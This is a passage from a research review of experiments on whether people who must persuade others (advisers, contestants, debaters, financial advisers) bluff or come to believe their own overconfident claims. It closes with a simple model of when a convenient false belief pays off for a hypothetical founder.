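The partner was in fact a program that Van Zant based on the choices of 101 real people and set to punish overconfidence. After the first round, an adviser gained nothing from expressing high confidence in a correct prediction. If the prediction was wrong, each extra percentage point of confidence lowered her odds of being hired next time by 5%. A typical adviser could have improved her chance of being hired by expressing less confidence.

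Across both groups, advisers and private predictors, people were right 53% of the time and expressed 81% confidence. Advisers were more overconfident than private predictors by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap was just as wide in the tenth round. There was weak evidence that private predictors became a little less confident after a mistake while advisers did not.

An adviser who keeps exaggerating after it has cost her money might be bluffing out of habit, or she might believe what she says. This experiment could not show which, because nobody asked advisers what they privately thought.

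Van Zant asked 362 people to give advice on five stocks, and then to judge the same stocks again in private, when they were paid to report their confidence honestly. Half stated their confidence in a sentence about their own skill ("I can accurately tell you whether..."), and half in a sentence about the stock's chance of rising or falling. The sentence about skill raised advisers' public confidence by 0.46 standard deviations. The difference between the two groups in private was small and not statistically significant.

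Van Zant ran another experiment with 220 people, keeping the sentence about skill but letting only half of the advisers earn more by being hired. These advisers expressed much more confidence than the others in public, but lowered it when they answered in private. Advisers without this incentive did not exaggerate. They were, if anything, slightly more cautious in public than in private, which counts against the idea that people exaggerate to be helpful.

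In the fourth experiment, which did not involve stocks, Van Zant showed 360 people five photographs and asked for ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the weight of the person in each one. The ranges contained the correct weight only 61% of the time. Half of the participants could earn up to $10 if an evaluator thought they were experts, and these participants gave narrower ranges when the evaluator might see their answers. Everyone also gave private ranges, in random order and without payment for accuracy.

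The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, from the three experiments that measured both public and private confidence. The Munich effect of 0.23 is in the same unit.

| Task and what varied | People | Effect on stated confidence | Effect on private confidence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks: a sentence about the adviser's skill | 362 | 0.46 | 0.14 (−0.06 to 0.35) |
| Stocks: pay for being hired | 220 | 0.70 | 0.07 (−0.20 to 0.33) |
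| Weights: pay for seeming expert | 360 | 0.39 | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.39) |

Van Zant also surveyed 94 professionals whose jobs involve giving advice, in fields such as finance, law, consulting and sales. Each described one occasion when convincing someone of their expertise mattered for their job or pay, and one when it did not. When it mattered, 37% said they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when it did not. Van Zant rewarded honest answers with larger donations to charity. Even so, a survey like this can only detect bluffing, because people who have deceived themselves would report that their confidence was appropriate.

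### Do the results conflict?

Van Zant concludes that the advisers exaggerated deliberately and did not deceive themselves. The evidence that they exaggerated deliberately is strong. People who stood to gain from looking competent claimed more confidence in public than in private, and someone who had wholly deceived herself would not have given a lower figure in private.

But people can bluff and deceive themselves at the same time. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of fire at the founder's battery plant, but she privately believes 5% and tells the investor 1%. The gap between 5% and 1% is a bluff, and the gap between 10% and 5% may be self-deception. Comparing her public and private figures reveals only the bluff. Detecting self-deception requires comparing her private figure with that of someone who had nobody to persuade.

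On that comparison, Van Zant's results are compatible with the Munich results. The three estimates for private confidence are all positive, and their intervals all include both zero and the Munich figure of 0.23. Their precision-weighted average is about 0.14, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.27. This average is rough because the experiments varied different things, but it fits a small effect on private belief better than no effect.

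The choice of comparison groups may also obscure part of any effect. In the experiment that varied the wording, advisers in both groups earned more if the partner hired them, so the groups would have looked alike even if this incentive had inflated everyone's private belief. The experiment that varied the money is closer to the Munich design, but with 220 people it is too small to rule out an effect of that size. Its participants without the incentive had also given advice to an audience, whereas the Munich controls did not expect one.

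Timing is another possible explanation. Contestants in Munich reported their private beliefs before they had to persuade the employer. Van Zant's stock advisers reported theirs after they had tried to persuade, when a flattering belief could no longer help them. Van Zant chose this order because, in Van Zant's view, people are especially prone to deceive themselves after making a public claim. But if self-deception serves persuasion, it might fade once the persuading is over. The results of Soldà and colleagues make this explanation less likely, because their essay writers remained more confident after they had finished persuading. That confidence could instead have lasted because writing the essays changed what they remembered.

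The experiments also differ in how much sincerity could help. Contestants in Munich knew that they would meet an employer face to face. Van Zant's advisers only sent a typed number to a stranger, so if self-deception serves persuasion, their private beliefs should have shifted less than the contestants' did, and they seem to have. Soldà's participants never met their reviewers either, but they had to write an essay, and conviction may help more with writing an essay than with filling in a percentage.

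The Munich and Van Zant experiments cannot isolate the effect of the kind of overconfidence, because their tasks, audiences and timing also differed. The Munich subjects judged their rank on an intelligence test, which many people care about for its own sake, while Van Zant's advisers judged how accurate their guesses about anonymous stocks were. The advisers may have had less wish to believe in their talent. They were also already very overprecise, with average confidence of 76% against accuracy of 54% in the experiment that varied the wording, and they remained overconfident in private.

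Differences in payment probably explain little. Schwardmann and van der Weele paid for accuracy, as did Soldà and colleagues, and Van Zant paid for accurate private answers in the two stock experiments in the table. The weight-guessing experiment, the third in the table, did not pay for private answers. It had the largest private effect of the three, as one would expect if some people keep bluffing when honesty earns them nothing.

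Van Zant's results strengthen the case that the Munich contestants believed what they reported. The stock advisers exaggerated much less once the audience was gone and they were paid for honest answers, which suggests that asking people confidentially and paying them for honesty removes most bluffing. However, the advisers had already made their claims, while the Munich contestants had yet to make theirs and so had more reason to keep their private answers consistent with what they would say.

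An experiment could settle much of this question by randomly assigning people to pitch face to face, send a typed message or have no audience, and measuring their private confidence before and after the attempt to persuade. If the need to persuade changes belief because sincerity makes people more persuasive, private confidence should rise most among those who expect to pitch in person, and it should rise before they begin.

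## Does sincere overconfidence make a speaker more convincing?

After the prospect of a prize had made the Munich contestants more confident, Schwardmann and van der Weele used interviews to test whether confidence helps people persuade. The 144 controls now played employers, and each met four contestants, one at a time, behind a partition. When a bell rang, the contestant said only a set sentence stating her chance of being in the top two. The employer then had a few seconds to study her face and posture before the bell rang again.

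Afterwards, employers estimated each contestant's chance of being in the top two. They could win €10 under the same betting rule as before, which gave them a reason to look for ability rather than just reward charm. A contestant earned €15 if a randomly chosen employer rated that contestant among their top two.

Each contestant had already seen a coloured ball. Black was good news but unreliable, so luck had made some contestants more confident than equally good rivals.

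### What a point of belief was worth

Among contestants with the same true result, employers gave estimates 5.65 percentage points higher for those who saw a black ball. From this difference and the ball's effect on contestants' beliefs, Schwardmann and van der Weele calculated that each extra percentage point of private belief raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57). Employers had little other information to judge by, and when contestants were equally confident, employers rated those who really were in the top two no higher than the rest.

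Simply comparing confident contestants with doubtful ones gives a smaller figure, 0.22. The gap between the two figures is well within the margin of error, but Schwardmann and van der Weele suggest it may arise because confident people also tend to have some off-putting trait, such as arrogance. They measured assertiveness, which did not explain the gap.

A confident contestant can persuade by naming a higher figure or by saying the same figure more convincingly. Among contestants who named the same figure, an extra point of private belief was still worth 0.29 points, while an extra point in the spoken figure was worth 0.28. Schwardmann and van der Weele conclude that words and manner mattered about equally. However, the small drop from 0.32 to 0.29 suggests that a lucky ball worked mostly through manner and hardly changed what contestants said.

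These figures suggest that bluffing achieves roughly half as much as sincere belief. Compared with a contestant who believes her chance is 60% and says so, one who believes 60% but says 80% would gain about 5.7 points, and one who both believes and says 80% would gain about 11.5. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because contestants chose which figure to name, and those who named high figures may have been bolder people who would have impressed employers anyway.

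The prize had raised contestants' confidence by 4.2 points. If each point raised an employer's estimate of a contestant's chance by 0.32 points, the prize would have raised that estimate by about 1.3 points (4.2 × 0.32), for example from 50% to about 51%. The researchers did not measure this effect, and the uncertainty about the 0.32 alone means it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4 points. Such an advantage would win the €15 only for a contestant who was almost level with a rival.

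Overconfidence also helps only against less confident rivals. The computer made each employer's four estimates add up to 200%, so one contestant could gain only if others lost. All four contestants knew about the prize, and if it made them all more confident, that could not raise their average rating or the number of winners. Similarly, if every founder who pitches to an investor with a fixed sum to spend becomes more confident, they cannot raise more money from him in total.

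The ball changed contestants' beliefs by giving them evidence, not by leading them to deceive themselves. A contestant who had done badly and saw a black ball was honestly mistaken, because the computer had given her misleading evidence. Someone who talked herself into the same belief might hold it less firmly and seem less sure. The black ball may also have cheered contestants up, and if employers responded to their good mood, the estimate of 0.32 overstates the effect of belief.

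### Employers who looked for signs of lying

In a third of the sessions, employers read a three-minute tutorial on lying before the interviews. It described four signs of lying from wikiHow: fidgeting, touching one's face, breathing fast, and facial expressions that don't match one's words. It also warned that avoiding eye contact is an unreliable sign. Contestants didn't know about the tutorial. If Trivers is right, sincere belief should help most with employers who had read it.

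Among employers who had taken the tutorial, the effect disappeared. Each extra point of belief lowered the employer's estimate by 0.25 points, but the interval ran from −0.60 to 0.10, so the true effect could easily be zero. These employers did seem to recognise ability. Among contestants with the same confidence and the same claim, they rated those who were truly in the top two about 14 points higher. This is surprising because the tutorial had taught them nothing about recognising who is good at puzzles.

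A failure of randomisation makes these results hard to interpret. About 12 of the 48 contestants in these sessions should have seen a ball of the misleading colour, but very few did. Nearly all the contestants in the top two saw a black ball and nearly all the others saw a red one. The ball therefore raised confidence mainly among contestants who had done well, so the researchers could hardly separate the effect of belief from that of ability. They say they report the data only for full disclosure. Their main result holds when they combine these sessions with the others, but they could not properly test whether sincerity helps more with suspicious listeners.

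### Persuading in writing

Sincere belief might also help people who never meet their audience. In the online experiment by Soldà and colleagues, 3,000 reviewers read the essays and guessed each writer's quiz score. On average, they guessed 22.36 correct answers for writers who had written the essay first and 21.82 for those who had estimated their own scores first.

The researchers found this difference highly significant (p = 0.005). Reviewers were also more generous to the essay-first writers relative to the writers' true scores, by 0.71 questions, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.123). The researchers' test compares the order of the guesses, not their averages. Neither difference would be significant in an ordinary comparison of averages using the reported standard errors.

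The online reviewers earned 25 cents no matter how well they guessed. In the Australian laboratory, where an accurate guess earned up to $10, reviewers guessed about one question higher for the essay-first writers, but this difference was not significant either. Reviewers in neither study found those writers' essays significantly more convincing overall.

Soldà and colleagues used the order of the tasks as an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of belief. They combined the two studies and looked at writers who had chosen which of their answers to check. Each additional question that these writers believed they had answered correctly raised reviewers' guesses by 0.63 questions. This estimate is valid only if the order of the tasks influenced reviewers solely through the writers' beliefs, an assumption the researchers again call restrictive.

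There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Writing the essays may have produced some of the confidence that supposedly made them persuasive. The order of the tasks also affected which facts writers could cite. Online, 46% of the essay-first writers who had chosen their feedback mentioned it in their essays, compared with 26% of the other group, and they had better results to mention. One of them, who had answered about two-thirds of the quiz correctly, told reviewers that the test was "a snap" and that nine of the ten checked answers were right. Nine out of ten might impress a reviewer even if the writer privately had doubts.

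The researchers reply that, in the laboratory, essay-first writers mentioned their feedback no more often than the other writers, yet the estimated effect of belief was significant. But the essay-first writers who mentioned it probably had better results to report, since their group had answered 75% of the checked questions correctly, compared with 62% in the other group.

A better test uses the online writers who all saw their results on the same ten questions. Some happened to do better on these ten than on the rest of the quiz, so luck raised their confidence, much as the ball did in Munich. Each extra question they believed they had answered correctly raised reviewers' guesses by about 0.31 questions, but the effect was only marginally significant. These writers could also tell reviewers about their lucky results, whereas the Munich contestants could name only a probability. In their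 published abstract, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence that confidence made writers more persuasive "suggestive".

### Judgements by classmates and teammates

*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) studied 73 first-year students at two London universities who met weekly in small tutorial groups. Almost none had known anyone in their group before university. After the first tutorial, the students privately predicted the grades and ranks that they and their classmates would get on the next assignment, and earned £1 for each exactly correct prediction.

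Among students with the same actual grade, those who expected to do better tended to get higher predictions from their classmates. The correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. About six weeks later, classmates predicted grades more accurately, but their predictions still tended to match students' own expectations, with correlations of 0.40 for grades and 0.47 for ranks.

This result has a simpler explanation than Trivers's theory, which Lamba and Nityananda think it supports. A student who argues well in a tutorial gives both herself and her classmates a reason to expect a good grade. If she then does badly on the assignment, they have all overrated her for the same reason, without deceiving themselves or each other. Comparing students with the same grade doesn't remove this problem, because one grade is a poor measure of ability. In the first week, students' grades were unrelated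 to both their own predictions and their classmates' predictions.

Anderson's conclusion that overconfidence brings status rests partly on experiments. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), Anderson, Brion and colleagues manipulated people's confidence and looked at how much status their teammates gave them. People also rated their own skills more highly after the researchers prompted them to want status, which fits the idea that people become overconfident when it is useful.

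*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports that the overconfident people in this research spoke first, dominated the conversation and showed little deference. People in groups rarely state their confidence outright and mostly show it through their manner.

### When the truth comes out

The Munich employers and Soldà's reviewers judged speakers and writers without knowing how well they had really done. Tenney and colleagues review earlier studies of audiences that did find out, and the results conflict. In some, eyewitnesses who had been confident but wrong about one memory became less believable about their other memories, and job applicants who had exaggerated a crucial skill lost their early lead, even over rivals who were no more skilled. But Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that overconfident people gained status in groups, and that their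 status did not fall below that of people with accurate views of themselves, even after the others saw how they had performed.

Tenney and colleagues noticed that the witnesses and applicants had put their confidence into words, while the people in the 2013 studies had mostly shown it through voice and posture. To test whether this mattered, they asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a task of judging emotions from photographs of faces. The partner's score would affect the chooser's chance of winning $50.

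Some participants read statements by two candidates. One claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round, and the other said he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched videos of two actors who discussed topics such as where they came from but didn't mention the practice round. The confident actor spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly.

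At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. The experimenters then told them that both candidates had scored below average. Only 40% of the readers still chose the confident candidate, but 67% of the viewers did. A replication with 201 people and a version with female actors produced similar patterns.

Participants also rated how much they wanted to work with each candidate and how much they trusted him to do well. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

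| Candidate | Before seeing scores | After seeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, in writing | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Cautious, in writing | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Confident, on video | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| Cautious, on video | 3.07 | 2.45 |

The confident candidate's final rating was almost the same in both groups, although it started higher and fell a little further in the written version. The final difference between the groups came mostly from the cautious candidate. In the written version, he had correctly said that he had done badly, and his rating held steady. In the video version, seeming unsure did not help him, and his rating fell once participants learned his score. When an audience comes to prefer the cautious speaker, it may be rewarding his accuracy as well as punishing his rival's error.

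Tenney and colleagues use plausible deniability to explain why overconfidence hurt candidates more in writing than on video. A man who leans back in his chair while describing his home town has made no claim about his score, so a bad score does not prove him wrong. When the researchers clearly tied a candidate's confident manner to a claim that could turn out false, overconfidence hurt him on video too.

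In these experiments, more than two-thirds of participants initially preferred the confident candidate, even though researchers had written the statements and actors performed the videos. A speaker can therefore persuade people without being sincere, at least for half a minute and when the speaker has little to lose. Participants couldn't tell whether the confident candidate had lied or made an honest mistake, so the experiments don't test von Hippel and Trivers's prediction that audiences forgive self-deceived people more readily than liars.

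Audiences seem to reward a speaker's confidence when they can't check whether it is justified, and may keep rewarding it if she never made a claim that could be proved wrong. They tend to punish it when she has committed herself in words and turns out to be wrong, as Van Zant's simulated partners did when they became less likely to hire advisers who had been confident and wrong. Self-deception can therefore be a handicap. A founder who privately doubts that her battery plant is safe knows which promises to avoid, and can seem sure of herself while keeping her claims vague. If she sincerely believes that the plant will pass its next fire test, she has no reason to avoid promising her investor that it will.

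## Do people also come to believe the case they are assigned to argue?

The Munich contestants overrated themselves, but the founder's 1% is a belief about a battery plant, and findings about one kind of belief may not apply to the other. Most people like to think they are clever and may need little encouragement to think so more firmly, but their self-esteem doesn't depend on the failure rate of a battery they have nothing to do with. People also judge their own ability partly from impressions that only they have, while the evidence about a plant's safety is in test reports that others can read. The need to persuade might therefore inflate people's opinions of themselves without changing their beliefs about the world.

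To test this, experimenters need people who badly want to win an argument about the world but have no other reason to prefer one answer. Competitive debaters nearly fit that description. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. They use "self-persuasion" to mean a shift in a person's private beliefs towards the position she has to argue.

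### Sides drawn at random

In each round of these tournaments, the organisers announce a motion and randomly assign two teams of two to propose it and two to oppose it. The teams have fifteen minutes to prepare and may not research the topic. The debaters were about 21 on average and had been debating for more than two years. They cared about winning, because experienced adjudicators rank the teams and good results bring status. Everyone knows that the draw is random, so her assigned side gives a debater no evidence about which side is right.

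The researchers surveyed debaters at the start of the tournament and then twice in each round, once after the fifteen minutes of preparation and again after the debate, which lasted about an hour. The 19 motions covered topics such as geoengineering, private military companies and the break-up of technology firms. One was "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement."

In one question on this motion, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, this would be convenient for debaters who proposed the motion. The researchers call answers to such questions factual beliefs.

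Debaters were also asked how confident they were in the case. Several rooms debated the same motion at once, and each debater stated the chance that a proposing team would come first in at least half of the other rooms. Leaving out her own room meant she had to judge the strength of the case and not her own skill. Finally, to show what she would support with money, she divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

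Debaters could win a prize for accurate answers to the first two questions. The chance of winning was 1 minus the square of their error. For example, a debater who said 70% had a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true (1 − 0.3²) and a 51% chance if it was false (1 − 0.7²). Under this rule, as under the betting rule in Munich, people do best by giving the answer they believe.

Before the draw, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After fifteen minutes of preparation, proposers rated facts favouring the motion 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than opposers did. Proposers were also 5.9 points more confident that proposing teams would win elsewhere. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and neither is plausibly due to chance. The gap in donations was tiny and not statistically significant, although the researchers suspect that debaters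 at the two online tournaments rushed this question, which was the last and most complicated.

These figures measure the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides. If both sides moved equally, being assigned a side shifted the average debater's factual belief by only about 3.5 points.

### How large is a quarter of a standard deviation?

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with those of seven laboratory studies in which people had to persuade or bargain. The average effect was 0.87 standard deviations in the laboratory studies and 0.18 across the three debating measures, or about 21% as large.

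The 21% understates the effect of debating on belief because it includes the donations. The two measures of belief alone averaged 28% of the laboratory effect. The laboratory average may also be too high, since journals are more likely to publish striking results and experimenters can choose topics where people are easily swayed. The researchers knew of only one of these experiments that anyone had repeated exactly, and the repetition produced about half the original effect.

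The debaters' factual beliefs shifted by 0.26 standard deviations. It is more useful to compare this with the two studies in which people had to persuade others of their own ability. By the same calculation, the effect was 0.31 standard deviations in Schwardmann and van der Weele's Munich study and 0.11 in Soldà's online study. So people's beliefs about the world seem to shift about as much as their beliefs about themselves, even when the claim doesn't help their self-esteem.

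The gap in factual beliefs varied widely between motions. It was 0.83 standard deviations on private military companies and 0.58 on funding geoengineering in place of efforts to limit climate change, the motion closest to a dispute about a risky technology. On seizing empty homes during a housing shortage, the estimate was in the opposite direction, at −0.28. These figures are rough because each motion had only about 120 answers, but the differences among them are larger than chance would explain. A debater's shift on one topic is therefore a poor guide to how far she would shift on another.

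### Checking the result

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the same data to test whether the result depended on the statistical methods used. When they adjusted for differences in the two sides' initial beliefs, the gap in factual beliefs fell only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. Several other methods gave similar results. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but only new debates could show whether the result would occur again.

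Brunetti and colleagues found an unexpected difference between proposers and opposers. Proposers gave facts that favoured the motion 9.3 points more credence after the draw than debaters had given them before it. If arguing against the motion persuaded debaters as well as arguing for it, opposers would have given these facts less credence, but they gave them 1.5 points more, a difference that chance could easily produce. This suggests that people persuade themselves when they argue for something but not when they argue against it.

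Schwardmann and colleagues had concluded that both sides shifted equally. Their comparison group was the online adjudicators, who heard the motion but had no side. Adjudicators gave the facts favourable to the motion an average probability of 54.6%, compared with 60.5% for proposers and 51.5% for opposers. Debaters had averaged about 50% before they heard any motion. Both findings make sense if hearing a motion makes everybody a little more willing to believe facts in its favour. Being assigned a side would then move proposers further in the same direction and opposers back to roughly where they had started.

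### An hour with the other side

The two sides' beliefs barely converged after the debate, even though both sides had heard the same arguments. The gap in factual beliefs was then 5.1 points, and the gap in confidence, which the researchers measured afterwards only online, was 7.9. Neither gap had changed significantly. The study had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller fall.

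The debaters did listen to the other side. Online, they could name an average of 2.8 opposing arguments before the debate and 3.5 after it. They also admitted that the balance of arguments had become less favourable to them, which they would hardly have done if they were only trying to save face. Yet the two sides still disagreed about the facts. When the online debaters answered questions about all their motions on the second day, the gap between the sides was still 4.1 points, although most had argued about something else in the meantime.

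Political disagreement, by contrast, shrank during the debates. Beforehand, debaters whose politics matched a motion rated facts in its favour as 4.6 points more likely than other debaters did. Afterwards, the gap was 1.4 points and no longer significant. Brunetti and colleagues, who divided left from right at a different point, found a smaller initial gap. Still, the hour of argument seems to have reduced political disagreement, which debaters had no reason to defend because many were arguing against their own politics, while preserving the disagreement between the assigned sides. A founder who spends an hour with critics of her plant might likewise change her mind about other things but still believe the claim she has to make to investors the next day.

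### More money, more experience

At the online tournaments, the prize for accuracy was randomly set at €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, a difference that could be a real effect or chance.

The tenfold increase is a weaker test of whether debaters believed their answers than it sounds, because small untruths still cost little under this rule, as they did in Munich. With €50 at stake, an answer 3.5 points away from a debater's honest belief costs her six cents on average, and only two of her many answers counted for payment. An answer 30 points off would cost her €4.50. The result is therefore better evidence against a few large bluffs than against many small ones.

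The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among debaters with less than the median number of years in debating and 4 points among the others. Debaters with more past success showed a similar reduction. But neither experience nor success reduced the gap in confidence. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the more experienced debaters may have been better informed or harder to sway before they took up debating.

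Adjudicators, many of them former debaters, expected this. When the researchers paid them to predict each side's answers, they predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, compared with an actual online gap of 7.8, and their prediction of the gap in confidence was almost exactly right. So the shift occurs even in a community that expects it. Similarly, a founder may know that founders tend to believe their own pitches without concluding that she believes hers too readily.

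### Arguments or advantage?

Unlike the Munich contestants, the debaters stated their beliefs after preparing their case, so the shift could be a by-product of collecting arguments, as Mercier suggests.

The debaters prepared one-sidedly, thinking of nearly one more argument on average for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. These estimates are reliable only if no hidden difference between debaters affected both their arguments and their beliefs, which is hard to check. They are also based on the number of arguments, not on how memorable or convincing each one was, so preparation may explain more than estimated.

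If debaters come to believe their side because belief makes them more persuasive, that belief should also help them win. Sides were drawn at random, so it is a fair test to compare debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to match their side with those whose beliefs did not. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched better, but the difference was only marginally significant. Even if it is real, sincerity may not be the reason, because a debater who already thinks the facts favour her side may have more to say in fifteen minutes. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot show whether the shift in belief is strategic self-deception or a by-product.

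### Deciding when to stop looking

Debaters had no access to new evidence while they prepared. A founder decides how many fire tests to order and which reports to read, so she has more ways to reach the belief she needs. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) gave people some control over the evidence they saw.

Scientific American describes an experiment in which participants watched short videos of a man called Mark and then wrote about him to persuade others. Some could earn a bonus by making him seem likeable, others could earn one by making him seem dislikeable, and the rest conveyed the impression they had formed. They could stop watching at any time. Some saw Mark behave well in the early videos and badly in the later ones, and others saw the reverse.

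People assigned to make Mark seem likeable stopped watching videos about him sooner if the flattering ones came first. They then thought better of him, and readers found what they wrote more convincing. People assigned to make him seem dislikeable stopped sooner if the unflattering videos came first. They then thought worse of him, and readers found their writing more convincing too.

Like Soldà's essay writers, these participants may have chosen what to see only to collect useful material. But they apparently also treated the videos as a fair sample of Mark's character, since their own opinions of him reflected what they had seen.

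The experiment is weaker evidence on whether belief makes people more persuasive, because those who had watched mostly flattering videos also had better stories to tell about Mark. Readers may have responded to the stories, as they may have in Soldà's studies.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

People can misreport their beliefs when asked. Researchers can instead look at what advisers choose for themselves when a bad choice costs them money.

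*Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) describes an experiment in which advisers recommended one of three gambles to a client who knew less than they did. The researchers designed the riskiest gamble so that few people would want it. More than half of the advisers who were offered a small bonus for recommending it did so, compared with almost none of the others.

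The advisers then chose a gamble for themselves, with no bonus. Slightly less than 10% of those who had never been offered the bonus took the riskiest gamble, compared with almost three times that share of those who had. The single payment also changed their advice to a second client. Again with no bonus, 30% of the previously paid advisers recommended the riskiest gamble.

Schwardmann and colleagues list this effect as 1.15 standard deviations in their comparison with laboratory results, which seems too high. If about 10% of one group and 27% of another choose a gamble, the gap is about 0.45 standard deviations. Correcting this would raise their 21% figure to only about 23%.

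In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, the full paper, Chen and Gesche propose that their result comes from advisers' wish to think of themselves as incorruptible, rather than from the need to persuade. An adviser who recommended the risky gamble for the bonus and then avoided it herself would have to admit that the money had swayed her. She can escape this by deciding that the gamble is rather good. This self-deception protects her self-image but does not help her convince the first client, whom she has already advised.

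It also differs from the founder's self-deception in that it distorts judgement rather than beliefs about the facts. These advisers knew the payoffs and odds of every gamble, but they changed their judgement of which one was worth taking. A founder could do the same with her plant by continuing to believe the risk is 10% and deciding that 10% is acceptable.

Professional advisers seem to believe in their advice too. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined the investments of a large group of Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers put their own money into the same kinds of expensive, actively managed funds they recommended. They also traded often and bought funds that had recently done well. They invested in much the same way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. The advisers would have earned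 more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

This is strong evidence that the advisers weren't bluffing, but it doesn't show that selling funds made them believe in the funds. People who already thought that skilled managers beat the market may be more likely to become advisers, and others may have learned that belief in training and been honestly mistaken. Schwardmann and colleagues mention self-persuasion as a possible explanation, but admit that this is speculative.

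In a later experiment, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked professional advisers and ordinary people how much of their money imaginary investors should put into risky assets. Both groups' answers depended partly on their own portfolios. Ordinary people don't sell advice for a living, so a match between an adviser's portfolio and her advice could arise without a need to persuade.

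### A result that did not hold up

In all these studies, people come to believe something because it suits them. Economists and psychologists have reported many similar effects, but some have not held up well in later studies.

*Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) had pairs of people play a "corruption game". One player divided 20 tokens between herself and a partner. The partner decided how much money the tokens were worth, and could take a private side payment in return for making them worth less. Some of the players dividing the tokens could take up to eight of their partner's, and others only two. Those who could take more did so, and were also more likely to believe that their partners had accepted the side payment, apparently to excuse their own greed. This was true even when they could win a prize for being right.

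Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated the basic game in Cologne with 118 people, a larger sample than the original, and found no such effect. On one measure, the result was reversed. Among dividers who could take only two tokens, 86% thought their own partner had taken the side payment, compared with 57% of those who could take eight. The actual share was 80%. Verrina changed some details, such as telling dividers about the limit from the start, which might have affected the results.

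Two other research teams repeated a variant of the game, with mixed results. One found the original pattern, but when it asked outsiders with nothing at stake, they believed the same as the players who could take more. The supposedly self-serving players may therefore have been realistic and the others too trusting. A gap between two groups' beliefs shows that their situations affected what they believed, but not which group is biased.

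Verrina's result does not directly contradict the debating study, because the corruption game has no audience to persuade. The debating study was much larger, and its researchers registered their plans in advance. But Verrina's result is a reason to give less weight to small studies such as Chen and Gesche's, which had 99 participants, until someone replicates them.

### From fifteen minutes to ten years

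A debater defends a position assigned by a draw for about an hour, and may argue the opposite kind of case in the next round. The founder chose her plant, has defended it for years, and will lose her company if she fails to convince people. So in some ways, her beliefs should shift further than a debater's. Over a season, a debater's shifts partly cancel out because they go in different directions, while the founder's all favor the plant. The founder also spends most of her time with people who work for the plant, whereas a debater has to listen to the other side's speeches.

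Other differences suggest that the founder's beliefs would shift less. Few debaters know what British people told a survey in 2018, and vague beliefs are easy to change. The founder knows her plant well and sees new test results every month. She also has more to lose from a mistake than the debaters, who risk only a few cents of prize money.

It is also unclear whether shifts accumulate with repetition. A debater who has just thought of four arguments for her side has learned something new, but a founder giving her fiftieth pitch mostly repeats the first. Her belief might have shifted in the first week and not changed since. The debaters' shift was still present the next day, but nobody measured it after that.

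A debater who would have given a statement a 50% chance and instead gives it 53.5% has raised the odds in its favour by a factor of about 1.15. If the founder lowered her odds of a fire by the same factor, her estimate would fall from 10% to 8.8%. Reaching 1% would take about 17 such shifts. If she pitched every week, she could get there within a few months, but only if each pitch moved her as much as the first and the effects lasted and added up.

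## When is a false belief worth what it costs?

A founder who came to believe her 1% risk estimate would use it both to persuade people and to run her plant. She would buy fewer sprinklers, pack the batteries closer together and skip the second inspection. The harm from such decisions should limit how far a useful belief drifts from the evidence. The small model below illustrates how, using invented numbers that are not estimates for real founders.

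Suppose the founder's evidence supports a risk of 10%, and she believes a figure lower by d. If d is 0.04, she believes 6%. The lower figure gains her kd in persuasion and costs her cd² in bad decisions, both measured in, say, millions of euros. A slightly wrong belief changes only a few decisions, and those were close calls. A belief that is twice as wrong changes about twice as many decisions and makes the average mistake about twice as bad, so the cost grows with the square of d.

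Her net gain, kd − cd², is largest when a little more distortion would add as much cost as gain. That happens when k = 2cd, so the best distortion is d = k/(2c). With k = 2 and c = 25, the best distortion is 2/50 = 0.04, and she believes 6%. The last column of the table shows what happens if other people bear half the cost.

| Her belief | Gain in persuasion | Cost of bad decisions | Net gain if she bears all the cost | Net gain if she bears half |
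|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| 6% | 0.08 | 0.04 | **0.04** | 0.06 |
| 4% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | **0.08** |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.075 |

In papers from 2002 and 2016, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat beliefs as assets. People hold them partly for their benefits, and accuracy is only one of those benefits.

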